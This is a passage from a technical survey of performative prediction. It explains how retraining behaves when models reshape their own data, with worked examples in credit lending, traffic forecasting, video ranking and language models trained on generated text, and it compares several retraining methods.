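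The restrictions are therefore a poor general description of real populations, but neither study shows that retraining failed to settle. A bank that doubts the restrictions can use methods that do not require continuity, or it can measure how its own borrowers respond.

### Outcomes seen only for accepted applicants

A cut-off also determines which outcomes a lender sees, because the lender has the features of everyone who applies but learns who repays only among those it approves. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that this problem, known as *selective labels*, can mislead retraining even when the population doesn't respond to the model.

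In their example, every applicant would repay a loan. Nine in ten have a feature x = −1 and the rest have x = 1. The model predicts a repayment probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where θ lies between 0 and some limit B, and the lender approves anyone with θx ≥ 0. Raising θ improves the forecasts for applicants with x = 1 but worsens them for everyone else, so the best fit to all applicants is θ = 0. But a lender that deploys any positive θ approves only people with x = 1. All of them repay, so the best fit to their records is θ = B.

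Refitting at B returns B again, so retraining settles after one round on the model with the highest loss in the range. A lender that started at exactly 0 would approve everyone, see all the outcomes and stay at 0. An arbitrarily small change in the first model is therefore enough to move the result from the best to the worst. This happens even though the population's sensitivity is zero, because the records the lender trains on still depend on θ. A lender that checked for stability by refitting on approved loans would not detect the problem.

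Valdrighi and colleagues propose a more cautious form of retraining. For each rejected applicant, the lender sets a lower and an upper limit on the chance of repayment. It then trains on the observed outcomes of approved applicants and an upper bound on the true average loss for rejected ones. Let κ be the largest distance between a model trained this way and the model trained with full information from the same deployment. If full-information retraining has ρ below 1, the cautious models eventually stay within about κ/(1 − ρ) of its stable point. They may keep moving within that distance because the cautious loss need not be smooth in the data.

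The guarantee is more useful when the limits are narrower. With no knowledge of rejected applicants, the limits are 0 and 1. Valdrighi and colleagues narrow them by assuming a maximum rate at which the chance of repayment can change with an applicant's features, which lets them use data on approved applicants to set limits for similar rejected ones. In a lending simulation where credit scores responded to the model, the average gap between the limits fell to about 0.08 after 400 rounds. The resulting model was closer to the full-information stable point than those from the other methods they tested, including training on approved applicants alone.

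A lender cannot determine that maximum rate from records of approved applicants, because repayment could change abruptly just below the cut-off, where it has no outcomes. The researchers also estimated the rate from a small set of applicants whom the lender approved at random. A real lender could do the same and see how people below its cut-off repay, though it would have some extra defaults.

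## Populations with memory, several learners, and models trained on their own output

The distribution map D(θ) leaves out the effects of earlier deployments and of other institutions' models, such as those of rival lenders. Text from a language model can also end up in the training data of its successors. All three complications change the convergence condition, though often by less than it first seems.

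### Populations that remember earlier models

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace D(θ) with a *transition map*, Tr. It takes the last round's data distribution and the model deployed now, and gives this round's distribution:

dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ).

The map is *ε-jointly sensitive* if, for any two distributions and any two models,

W₁(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d′; θ′)) ≤ εW₁(d, d′) + ε‖θ − θ′‖.

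The first term limits how much of a past difference carries over, and the second limits the response to the model. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable pair, a model and a distribution that reproduce each other, if

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

This looks stricter than the earlier condition, ε < γ/β. For squared error, where β = γ, the limit on ε falls from 1 to ½. In the paper's example, the outcome is 1 plus ε times the last outcome plus ε times the forecast, θ. Refitting sets the forecast to the last outcome, so each retraining changes θ to 1 + 2εθ. At ε = 0.6, the forecasts grow without limit. Without memory, the outcome would be 1 + 0.6θ and retraining would converge to 2.5.

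The difference arises because ε measures only the initial response to a change in θ. If the bank in this example leaves θ in place, the outcome settles at (1 + εθ)/(1 − ε), so the eventual response per unit of θ is ε/(1 − ε), or 1.5 at ε = 0.6. Brown and colleagues show that, in general, the long-run distribution a model produces has a sensitivity of at most ε/(1 − ε). Their condition is algebraically the same as requiring this bound times β/γ to be below 1. The usual condition therefore still applies to populations with memory, but to the full eventual response, which a bank that measures ε a month after deployment may badly underestimate.

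A long-run distribution may not exist if ε is 1 or more. For example, drivers who avoid the road that was jammed the day before could alternate between two roads forever, even if the navigation app never changed its model.

### What the learner sees when the response is slow

Suppose that in each round a share w of the population catches up with the current model:

dₜ = (1 − w)dₜ₋₁ + wD(θₜ).

Suppose w is ¼ per month in the earlier loop, where the full response to θ is an outcome of 1 + 0.5θ. The population has settled at an outcome of 1 under a forecast of 0. The bank refits, gets a new forecast of 1 and deploys it.

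| Months after deployment | Average outcome if the bank keeps θ = 1 | Average outcome if the bank refits monthly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 1.219 | 1.234 |
| 3 | 1.289 | 1.330 |
| 6 | 1.411 | 1.551 |
| 12 | 1.484 | 1.799 |
| Long run | 1.5 | 2 |

After one month the bank has seen its forecast move from 0 to 1 and then to 1.125. Estimating feedback from these two updates would give 0.125 and a stable forecast of 1.14, while the true values are 0.5 and 2. From the next update on, the ratio between successive updates is 0.875, which could be mistaken for strong feedback. The ratio equals 1 − ¼ × (1 − 0.5), so it depends on both the strength of the response and its slowness. Extrapolating from it still gives the correct stable forecast. A bank that stops retraining when updates fall below 0.15 would stop at 1.125, which is 0.875 below the stable forecast.

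The proof by Brown and colleagues also works with separate constants for memory and response. Here a difference in past data carries over by a factor of 1 − w, the response to the model is at most wε, and the refit moves by at most β/γ per unit of change in the data. The contraction factor is therefore at most

(1 − w) + wρ = 1 − w(1 − ρ),

which is below 1 whenever ρ is below 1. A slow response of this kind leaves the convergence condition unchanged and only makes retraining slower. At ρ = 0.5 and w = 0.1, a thousandfold cut in the error takes up to 135 retrainings instead of 10. The single ε in the joint definition hides this, because it has to cover the larger of the two constants. With w = 0.1 it is at least 0.9, so for squared error the condition fails however weakly people respond.

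A slow response can even help retraining converge. In the earlier loop with a full response of 4 − 3θ, retraining on fully adjusted data diverges. If only a tenth of the population responds each round, and the average outcome starts at 0, retraining converges to 1. It produces the same forecasts as gradient steps of size 0.1, because moving the population a tenth of the way each round has the same effect as moving the learner a tenth of the way. As with gradient steps, this makes a diverging loop converge only if the loop is self-defeating.

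### Waiting for the population to settle

A bank could wait until people have adjusted to each model before refitting. Brown and colleagues show that this also converges under their assumptions, but it takes longer than refitting every round. For the loop in the table, twelve monthly refits leave 20% of the initial error after a year, while a single refit at the end of the year leaves 52%. The single refit takes a twelfth as much computation.

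Waiting longer between refits can prevent convergence when the feedback is strongly self-defeating. In the loop 4 − 3θ with w = 0.1, refitting every round multiplies the error by 0.6 each time, so retraining converges. Refitting every twelfth round gives the population time to complete most of its response, so each refit multiplies the error by about −1.9 and retraining diverges.

Brown and colleagues also consider groups that learn about the model at different times, with one responding to the current model, another to the previous one, and so on. They prove that retraining every round and retraining only after every group has caught up both converge when ε < γ/β. In the one-variable loop with three equal groups and an outcome of c + aθ, retraining every round converges for any a between −3 and 1, so the delay again helps only when feedback is self-defeating.

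They simulated three such groups with the credit data that Perdomo and colleagues used. At ε = 1 and ε = 25, waiting required fewer refits, but retraining every round took less time overall at every setting they tried. Accuracy was high well before the parameters converged, so a bank that cares only about accuracy might not need to wait for a stable model. Waiting also reduced the best-informed group's advantage over the first ten rounds at ε = 25. That group received about 2.4% more low-risk predictions than the worst-informed group under ordinary retraining, and 2.1% more when the bank waited.

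Memory can also link one data point to the next. In *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, Li and Wai (2021) let each new data point depend on the previous one as well as the current model, and the learner takes one gradient step per data point. The data then form a *Markov chain*, a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the present one, and the model alters the chain as it runs. Li and Wai prove that the expected squared distance to the stable point falls in proportion to 1/k after k steps if ε < γ/β and the steps are small enough. Their β covers both kinds of smoothness. Their ε measures the sensitivity of the distribution that the chain would approach under a fixed model, so the condition has no extra term for memory. A chain whose past affects it for longer requires smaller steps and leaves a larger error. In their credit simulation,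 at ε = 0.01, convergence was slightly slower when borrowers adjusted more slowly.

Finding the performative optimum requires more waiting, because the learner needs to know how each model performs on the data it produces. Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*, use the example of a city that announces new parking prices each quarter, while drivers take time to adjust. If a quarter of the remaining drivers adjust each month, 75% of the first month's data still reflect earlier prices, compared with 3% of the twelfth month's. Their methods therefore hold each price for a while before changing it. The guarantee assumes that the performative risk is strongly convex, which holds for data that shift linearly with the decision if ρ is below ½. In a simulation based on a parking-price pilot, Ray and colleagues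 found prices that brought occupancy closer to its target and were lower overall.

All of these results assume that the transition rule stays fixed. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to verify this, so their theorem is best read as describing what happens if the assumption holds.

### Several learners

When several navigation apps forecast travel times on the same roads, drivers' responses to all of the forecasts determine how long the trips take. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the framework to such cases. A set of models is a stable equilibrium if each is the best fit to the data that the whole set produces.

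For learner i, let ρᵢ = εᵢβᵢ/γᵢ, where εᵢ is the sensitivity of that learner's data to everyone's parameters together. Narang and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique equilibrium if

√(ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρₙ²) < 1.

As Farina and Perdomo note, this condition gets harder to satisfy as the number of learners grows. It can fail even when the learners don't affect each other. Four banks in four countries, each with ρ = 0.8 and no customers in common, give a value of 1.6, although each bank's retraining loop converges on its own.

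Mahrous and Di Pietro keep track of who affects whom. Let aᵢⱼ be the most that a one-unit change in learner j's model can change the gradient of learner i's average loss, and let γᵢ be the strong convexity of learner i's loss. Their matrix Γ has the entries

Γᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ/γᵢ.

Γᵢⱼ bounds how far learner i's refit moves per unit of change in learner j's model, by the same argument that proved the single-learner theorem. If two runs of the system start from different models, and d is the vector of distances between them, with one entry per learner, then the distances are at most Γd after one retraining, Γ²d after two, and so on. If the spectral radius r(Γ) is below 1, these distances shrink to zero and retraining converges to a unique equilibrium from every start.

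Four learners in a ring show how different the two conditions can be. Each learner's data depend only on the previous learner's model, with strength 0.8. The table follows an error of 1 that starts in the first learner's model.

| Retrainings | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learner 3 | Learner 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
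| 4 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The error shrinks by a fifth each time it passes to the next learner, and r(Γ) is 0.8. The condition of Narang and colleagues gives √(4 × 0.8²) = 1.6, because it allows for the possibility that a change in one learner disturbs all four at full strength. The two conditions agree when every learner affects every learner equally. For example, if each of the four learners affects all four, itself included, with strength 0.2, both conditions give 0.8.

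Adding learners makes a loop less stable only if they add influence over the outcome or new paths for that influence. Suppose three apps forecast the same travel time, and the outcome moves by 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 per unit of change in their respective forecasts. Then r(Γ) is the sum, 0.9. Splitting the largest app into several smaller ones would leave r(Γ) at 0.9 as long as drivers' total response stayed the same.

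Γ is difficult to measure. Each entry describes how one bank's data would change if another bank deployed a different model, but Mahrous and Di Pietro point out that a common shock, such as a recession, can be mistaken for one bank's influence on another.

### Above the threshold

A system can fail this test and still be stable. Mahrous and Di Pietro therefore prove only that, in some systems above the threshold, no learning method does well for a certain period.

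With a single learner, their construction amounts to an outcome of

±Δ + (1 + h)θ + noise,

where h is the distance above the threshold and the learner does not know the sign of Δ. The stable point is −Δ/h if the sign is positive and +Δ/h if it is negative. At h = 0.01, the two possibilities are 200Δ apart. The noise has a variance of 8Δ²/h, which is a standard deviation of about 28Δ. After 50 rounds with one observation each, the learner knows the constant only to within about 4Δ, too imprecisely to tell +Δ from −Δ. It will often be on the wrong side, where its loss exceeds the loss at the stable point by at least Δ²/2 per round. The expected excess therefore grows in proportion to time, for a period of order 1/h. With several learners, even one that saw everyone's data would face the same difficulty.

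This is weaker evidence for a threshold at 1 than it may seem, because the same calculation works just below 1. With an outcome of ±Δ + 0.99θ and the same noise, the stable points are again 200Δ apart, the sign is just as hard to detect, and the guaranteed excess is the same. Mahrous and Di Pietro show that the total excess loss stays bounded when r(Γ) is below 1, but that result assumes that learners see the exact distribution each round. The construction therefore mainly shows that noise causes excess loss near the threshold, on either side of it. The guaranteed excess is also small compared with the unavoidable loss from the noise alone, which at h = 0.01 is 400Δ² per round, about 800 times as large.

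### From convergence to chaos

When learners take steps too large for the feedback they face, their models may never settle, even into a regular cycle. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies learners that predict the same outcome from the same features. Each model is a set of non-negative weights that add up to 1. Each feature's effect on the outcome is a fixed coefficient minus the learners' weights on that feature, with each weight multiplied by that learner's influence, so the feedback is self-defeating. Let K be the sum of the influences. The learners use *exponentiated gradient descent*, which multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on the gradient and then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

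If the features vary enough to determine the coefficients, this system has exactly one stable set of models, and it is also the performative optimum. Whether the learners reach it depends on K and on the learning rate η, which sets the size of their steps. In a simple symmetric case, there are two uncorrelated features with variance 1, the stable weights are ½ and ½, and all learners start alike. Near the stable point, each update multiplies the error by about

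1 − η(1 + K).

The learners therefore converge when they start nearby if η(1 + K) is below 2. At η = 0.1, K must be below 19. If each learner has an influence of 1, 18 learners would settle and 20 would not, unless they took smaller steps.

Piliouras and Yu prove both halves of this in general. Small enough learning rates lead to convergence for any fixed influences, but a large enough K can produce *Li–Yorke chaos* at any fixed learning rate, even with two features and a single learner. This means that there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two runs repeatedly come arbitrarily close and move apart again. Predicting the models far ahead would then require knowing the starting point more precisely than is possible. Each weight must stay between 0 and 1, so an overshoot can't grow forever, which helps explain why the result is chaos and not divergence.

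Piliouras and Yu suggest hedge funds as an example, with each fund's capital as its influence. The sign of the feedback seems to fit road traffic better, because funds that buy when they forecast a high price tend to push the price up. The chaos is a property of this update rule in a constructed market. Piliouras and Yu support it with simulations, some with noisy gradients, but not with data from real forecasters.

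### Models trained on their own output

A language model affects its successors' training data directly when developers train them on text it has generated. Hardt analyzes this loop for models that predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Let P* be the true distribution of the next token in real text, let Pₜ be the model's distribution after t rounds, and let q be the share of generated text in the training data. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training reproduces the distribution of the training data, so

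Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − q)P* + qPₜ.

Each round multiplies the difference between the model and the real text distribution P* by q, the share of training text that is model-generated. With 10% real text, q is 0.9, and after ten rounds the error is 35% of the starting model's error. Adding real text has the same effect as adding records from borrowers whom a bank's model does not affect.

The share of real text can also change from round to round. Hardt proves that the starting model's influence fades completely if and only if the shares add up to infinity over all rounds or some round uses only real text. If the shares are ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their sum is infinite, and the error after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of its starting value and goes to zero. If they are ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum is finite, and the error approaches half its starting value.

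Real models can't match real text perfectly, but a similar argument works near the best fit. With log loss, the usual loss for language models, a model is a best fit to unlimited data from itself. The best fit to real data is therefore also a best fit to a mixture of real data and its own output, which makes it a stable point. For a model with one parameter, let A be the curvature of the average loss on real data at that point and F the curvature on the model's own output. The local test from earlier then gives

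J = qF / ((1 − q)A + qF).

J is below 1 whenever A is positive and q is below 1, so any fixed share of real data is enough for local convergence. The speed of convergence depends on the fit. At q = 0.9, J is 0.9 if the two curvatures are equal and 0.95 if F is twice A. With several parameters, the eigenvalues of J also stay below 1.

### Model collapse and accumulated data

Hardt cites several studies from 2024 that found that models trained repeatedly on generated text can lose parts of the original distribution or degenerate in other ways, which is called *model collapse*. Hardt's formula doesn't produce model collapse. With q = 1, it gives Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ, so the model never changes.

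Finite samples can account for at least part of the difference. Suppose a rare word appears three times on average in each round's training text. There is about a 5% chance that it does not appear at all in a given round. A model that estimates probabilities by counting would then give the word a probability of zero and never generate it again, so the word could return only through real text.

Sampling errors also add up across rounds. Suppose a model estimates a single average from n records per round, and its output has the same spread as the real data. The table gives the typical error as a multiple of the error from one real dataset of n records. The first round always uses real data.

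| Data used in each later round | After 20 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the latest model only | 4.6 | Grows without limit |
| 90% output of the latest model, 10% new real data | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 50% output of the latest model, 50% new real data | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| All earlier data plus n records from the latest model | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The error stays small in the last row even with no new real data. The k-th batch is only 1/k of the accumulated data, so its sampling error is weighted by 1/k, and the squares of these weights have a finite sum. This agrees with Bertrand and colleagues (2024) and Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), which Hardt cites as showing that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilize such loops. The arrangement in the first row is the riskiest, and a developer can avoid it by keeping old data.

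Keeping all the old data slows recovery from a poor first model. Hardt shows that when developers add fixed amounts of real and generated text to a growing pool each round, the starting error shrinks only like t^−f over t rounds, where f is the real share of the additions. If f is 10% and the initial pool is as large as each addition, 81% of the starting error remains after ten rounds, 66% after a hundred and 52% after a thousand. If developers used only the newest text, with the same 10% real share, about 0.003% would remain after a hundred rounds. Accumulation preserves the first dataset, which is good if that dataset was real text and bad if it was mostly the output of a weak model. Hardt also assumes that P* stays fixed. If real language changes, a large old pool will slow the model's adjustment to it.

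Developers also train on each other's output, so the loop can have several learners. Suppose one developer uses no real text and trains on equal amounts of its own output and a competitor's. The competitor uses 10% real text and 45% from each model. Each round multiplies the two models' errors by a matrix with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.45, 0.45), which has a spectral radius of 0.95. With unlimited data, both models therefore converge to the true distribution, even though the first developer uses no real text. If the competitor also stopped using real text and split its training data equally between the two models, the spectral radius would be 1 and the average of the two models' errors would never shrink.

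## Retraining methods that tolerate stronger feedback

A bank whose models keep shifting with each retraining can change the loss it minimizes, the data it trains on, the size of its updates, or the number of models it deploys. Each change lets retraining settle in some cases where plain retraining would not, but each also has a drawback.

### Penalizing large predictions

On the video platform described earlier, plain retraining turns a prediction f(x) into s(x) + b·f(x), which converges only if b is between −1 and 1. Hardt shows that a penalty widens this range. If the platform adds λf² to the squared error, the best prediction for a video is its average watch time divided by 1 + λ, so

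fₜ₊₁(x) = (s(x) + b·fₜ(x)) / (1 + λ).

The feedback coefficient shrinks from b to b/(1 + λ), so retraining converges whenever b is between −(1 + λ) and 1 + λ. With λ = 2b, the new coefficient is below ½ for every positive b.

A penalty works for other losses too. Adding (λ/2)‖θ‖² raises the strong convexity constant from γ to γ + λ and does not change ε or β, so ρ falls to εβ/(γ + λ). If ε is finite, a large enough λ brings ρ below 1.

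The drawback is that the penalty changes where retraining settles. The penalized predictions converge to s(x)/(1 + λ − b), and at that point people watch 1 + λ times as long as the platform predicts. The table shows this for a video with s = 2 minutes.

| b | λ | b/(1 + λ) | Prediction that retraining reaches | Actual watch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
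| 3 | 0 | 3 | None | – |
| 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Hardt answers that the platform can undo the distortion. The ratio of two successive updates is now b/(1 + λ), so the platform can multiply it by 1 + λ to get b, then work out s and the unpenalized stable prediction, s/(1 − b). This recovers the correct 10 minutes when b = 0.8, but gives a useless −1 minute when b = 3. Because 1 − b is then negative for every video, the unpenalized stable predictions also rank the videos in reverse order. The penalized predictions rank them correctly, and Hardt's main claim is only that the ranking stays correct.

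A penalty can also improve the ranking when feedback varies between videos, because a large penalty makes differences in b matter less. In the earlier example, the video with s = 3 and b = 0.2 had a stable prediction of 3.75 minutes, lower than the 5 minutes for the video with s = 2 and b = 0.6. With λ = 1, the predictions become 1.67 and 1.43 minutes, so the order matches s. Any λ above 0.4 is enough for this pair.

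If only the ranking matters, the platform can rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each refit instead of penalizing them. Hardt proves that the rescaled predictions approach the direction of s if b is positive and the same for all videos, unless they start in exactly the opposite direction. When feedback is nine times as strong as the signal, plain retraining would diverge, but with rescaling the predictions converge slowly, and the tangent of half the angle between them and the signal shrinks by at least 10% a round.

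Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularization can eliminate the meaningful equilibria of a loop. They give no example, but the earlier loop with outcome 2·tanh(θ) is one. It has stable points at about −1.915, 0 and 1.915. A penalty of λ = 0.5 moves the outer points to about ±1.03. At λ = 1 they merge with the one at 0, and with any larger penalty every bank ends up at 0, the stable point that plain retraining moves away from. The bank could not recover the outer points from two updates near 0, because these would give b = 2 and s = 0, and the formula would return 0 again.

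Each position is right about a different kind of loop. Hardt's linear model has only one stable point (unless b is 1), so a penalty can move that point but cannot remove a choice between stable points. But if a loop has several stable points, a penalty strong enough to bring ρ below 1 must remove all but one.

The penalty set by the theorem can also be much larger than convergence requires. In the credit simulation described earlier, a guarantee at ε = 1 would require γ to exceed about 2, while the researchers used 0.054. In the version with one feature, this increase would shrink the model's weight from 0.35 to about 0.045, although retraining already converges without it. A bank would do better to raise λ gradually and stop when its model updates start to shrink.

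### Penalizing change, and training on older data

A bank can penalize changes to the model instead of its size, which leaves the stable point unchanged. In the loop where refitting turns θ into c + aθ under the loss ½(y − θ)², adding (λ/2)(θ − θₜ)² has the same effect as taking gradient steps of size 1/(1 + λ). Retraining then converges for a between −(1 + 2λ) and 1, so, like small gradient steps, the penalty prevents divergence only when overshooting causes it. Khorsandi and colleagues analyzed this kind of retraining for general losses and found no better guarantee in terms of ρ than the one for plain retraining.

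Their main proposal is to train on older data as well. The simplest version uses an equal mixture of the data from the last two deployments. This leaves the set of stable points unchanged, because at a stable point both datasets come from the same distribution. In the one-variable loop, the error e follows

eₜ₊₁ = (a/2)(eₜ + eₜ₋₁).

If errors are multiplied by a factor x each round, then x² = (a/2)(x + 1), and retraining converges if both solutions are smaller than 1 in absolute value. For a between −8 and 0, the solutions are complex and have absolute value √(|a|/2), which is below 1 when a is above −2. For positive a, the larger solution reaches 1 at a = 1. Averaging two datasets therefore converges for a between −2 and 1, whereas plain retraining needs a between −1 and 1.

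| a | Error factor, latest data only | Error factor, last two datasets |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.87 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.07 |

Averaging n datasets extends the convergence range to −n < a < 1. The upper limit stays at 1 because, if every past model was too high and a is above 1, each past dataset leads to a model even higher than the one that produced it. Averaging therefore stops oscillation but not runaway growth, and it slows down self-fulfilling loops that would have converged without it.

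Khorsandi and colleagues state a more general result based on the earlier prediction-based condition, √ε·M/γ < 1. They say that averaging two datasets raises the limit from 1 to 2/√3, or about 1.155, if deployments barely change how common each kind of applicant is. This is hard to reconcile with the last row of the table. Suppose an outcome is 1 or −1 with mean 1.1θ, the loss is ½(y − θ)², and θ must lie between −0.02 and 0.02. Then √ε·M/γ is about 1.12, and a lemma behind the theorem implies that each update is at most 0.97 times the larger of the two before it. But θ's distance from 0 grows by about 7% each round until θ reaches the edge of its range. The theorem seems to need a further assumption that excludes feedback loops like this one.

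They also proved that, for loops that meet the usual premises, no weighting of past datasets can guarantee that the error shrinks by a better factor than about ρ/2 per round. At ρ = 0.5, guaranteeing a thousandfold cut in error therefore takes at least 5 retrainings, compared with 10 for the plain method. Memory and training time grow in proportion to the number of datasets the bank keeps.

### Gradient steps when the loss is not convex

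A neural network's best fit is generally not unique, as noted earlier, and finding one may be impractical, so the retraining map is not a useful description of what the bank does. Li and Wai therefore ask for less in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*. They look for a model at which the average gradient on the model's own data is nearly zero:

‖E[∇ℓ(z; θ)]‖² ≤ δ, with z drawn from D(θ).

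If the loss is strongly convex and θ is unconstrained, a model that satisfies this with δ = 0 is a stable point. For other losses, it might be a local minimum or even a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions.

The procedure is ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with a new deployment after each data point. The loss need not be convex, but its gradient must change smoothly with the parameters. The loss must also either change by at most L_z per unit of change in a data point, or be bounded, in which case ε is measured in total variation distance. Over T steps, the average squared gradient then falls like 1/√T toward a remaining error, or bias, proportional to ε.

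The bias arises because each update lowers the loss on the current data but also shifts the data, which can raise the loss. Let g be the average gradient on the current data and η the step size. If the bank knows g exactly, a small step lowers the loss on the current data by at least η‖g‖²/2. The step has length η‖g‖, so deploying the new model shifts the data by up to εη‖g‖ and can raise the loss by up to L_z·εη‖g‖. The loss is therefore guaranteed to fall only while ‖g‖ is above 2L_z·ε, which leaves a squared gradient of up to 4L_z²ε². Smaller steps don't reduce this bound, because they shrink the guaranteed decrease and the possible increase by the same factor.

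When each step uses one data point, the step has some length even when g is zero, because individual gradients are noisy. The possible rise in loss is then proportional to ε times the noise, and the bias is of order ε instead of ε². Making many updates between deployments cancels much of the noise and brings the bias back toward order ε². At ε = 0.01, this reduces the bias from 0.01 toward 0.0001, ignoring constants.

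The guarantee has no upper limit on ε, but it is uninformative when ε is large. For example, suppose the loss is √(1 + (y − θ)²), for which L_z is 1, and the outcome is always θ + 1, so ε is also 1. Retraining then increases θ forever, and the squared gradient stays at ½. The bound only limits the squared gradient to 4, which adds no information because the squared gradient of this loss can never exceed 1.

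### Randomizing over models

The three approaches so far still look for one model, and some loops have no stable one. Farina and Perdomo, in their paper on online algorithms, let the bank choose at random among several. A random choice μ among models is a *stable mixture*, up to a tolerance δ, if no single model φ would have an average loss more than δ lower on the data that the mixture produces:

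E[ℓ(z; θ)] ≤ E[ℓ(z; φ)] + δ for every φ,

where θ is drawn from μ and then z from D(θ).

Such mixtures come from *no-regret algorithms*, a standard tool for making repeated decisions against an opponent. In round t the bank deploys θₜ and sees a data point zₜ. Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best in hindsight:

regret = Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min over φ of Σ ℓ(zₜ; φ).

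An algorithm has no regret if this total grows more slowly than T, even when the opponent picks each loss after seeing θₜ. Such algorithms are suitable here because the population, like the opponent, responds to the deployed model.

Farina and Perdomo prove that the mixture giving equal weight to θ₁, …, θ_T is stable up to regret/T. The proof fixes a rival model φ and considers its average advantage over the mixture,

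(1/T) Σ E[ℓ(z; θₜ) − ℓ(z; φ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

The bank doesn't see these expected values, only the differences on its actual data,

(1/T) Σ [ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − ℓ(zₜ; φ)].

By the definition of regret, the second quantity is at most regret/T. The two quantities differ only by sampling error, which averages to zero because the past data determine θₜ before zₜ is freshly drawn from D(θₜ). The expected advantage of φ is therefore also at most regret/T, and since φ was arbitrary, no single model can beat the mixture by more than that. This bound holds on average over the data the bank might see, and a version that holds with high probability adds a term of order about 1/√T.

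The proof never compares D(θ) with D(θ′), so it needs no assumption about the distribution map. It holds however strongly or abruptly the data distribution changes with θ.

In the earlier guessing example, where the outcome drops from 1 to 0 once the guess reaches ½, an equal mixture of the two guesses that plain retraining produces, 0 and 1, isn't stable. Its squared error is 1, while a constant guess of ½ would have an error of ¼ on the same data. Suppose that the bank instead refits to all the data it has ever collected, so that each guess is the average of the outcomes so far. Starting from 0, the guesses are

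0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, 0.4, ½, 0.43, …

and they close in on ½. Outcomes of 0 and 1 remain about equally common, and ½ is the best single guess for them. The best constant guess beats the mixture by 0.19 after 10 rounds, 0.025 after 100 and 0.003 after 1,000. In this loop the mixture is also nearly optimal, because ½ is the performative optimum.

The rate depends on the loss. Suppose its gradients are never longer than M and the allowed models are never more than W apart. If the loss is strongly convex at every data point, retraining on all past data gives

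δ = (M²/2γ)(1 + ln T)/T.

Gradient steps of size 1/(γt) do equally well. If the loss is merely convex, gradient steps with sizes proportional to 1/√t give δ = 1.5·MW/√T. With M, W and γ all equal to 1, reaching δ = 0.01 takes about 340 rounds with steps of size 1/(γt) and 22,500 with steps proportional to 1/√t. Squared error and log loss in a linear model fall between these two cases. They are not strongly convex at each data point, but the *online Newton step*, which also tracks curvature, achieves a δ of order d·ln(T)/T, where d is the number of parameters.

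The proof extends to any number of learners, with no limit on their influence. But the mixture is over whole rounds, so four banks using it would all have to draw the same past round. For populations with memory, the guarantee is only that no fixed model would have done much better on the data produced by the models in the order the bank deployed them. Redeploying the same models in a random order might produce different data.

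### Reaching a stable mixture in few deployments

If each round uses one data point, hundreds of rounds require little data, but they also require hundreds of deployments. In a second paper, Farina and Perdomo give the example of a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. They therefore count deployments, and they show how to find a stable mixture with about d·log(1/δ) deployments.

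The method works by elimination. Let S(θ) be the average gradient at θ on the data that θ produces. If the loss is convex, switching to another model φ can lower the loss on those data by at most S(θ)·(θ − φ). The bank starts with a region containing all allowed models, deploys a model θ near its center, and collects enough data to estimate S(θ). It then discards every φ for which S(θ)·(θ − φ) is negative, since those models have a higher loss than θ on the data θ produced. It repeats these steps in the remaining region, and each cut removes a fixed share of the volume.

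Once the region is small enough, no rival beats *every* deployed model by more than δ. By the minimax theorem for two-player games, the bank can then weight the deployed models so that no rival beats their weighted *average* by more than δ. The bank can compute these weights from records it already has.

In the guessing example, the first deployment is ½. The outcome is 0, which favors lower guesses, so the bank discards everything above ½. It then deploys ¼, sees an outcome of 1, and discards everything below ¼. The next deployments are 0.375, 0.4375 and 0.46875, all with an outcome of 1. After these five, a mixture that picks ½ with probability 0.515 and 0.46875 otherwise is stable up to 0.016. Each further deployment halves the gap, so it reaches 0.002 after eight deployments in total. Refitting to all past data would take more than a thousand rounds to get that close.

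The method needs more data in exchange. For strongly convex losses, it uses about 1/δ data points per deployment and d/δ in total, where d is the number of parameters, while the no-regret approach uses about 1/δ in total. For other convex losses, the totals are d/δ² for this method and 1/δ² for the no-regret approach. These figures omit constants and logarithms. The number of deployments also grows with d, roughly as d·log(1/δ). With ten parameters and δ = 0.01, that is 46 deployments, or nearly four years if they are monthly, ignoring constants. With a million parameters it is 4.6 million, and the no-regret approach would need far fewer.

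Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when δ is small relative to 1/d. They build loops in which each deployment reveals only the value and slope of an unknown convex function at one point. Finding a stable mixture would mean locating the function's minimum, which earlier work had shown takes about d·log(1/δ) such observations.

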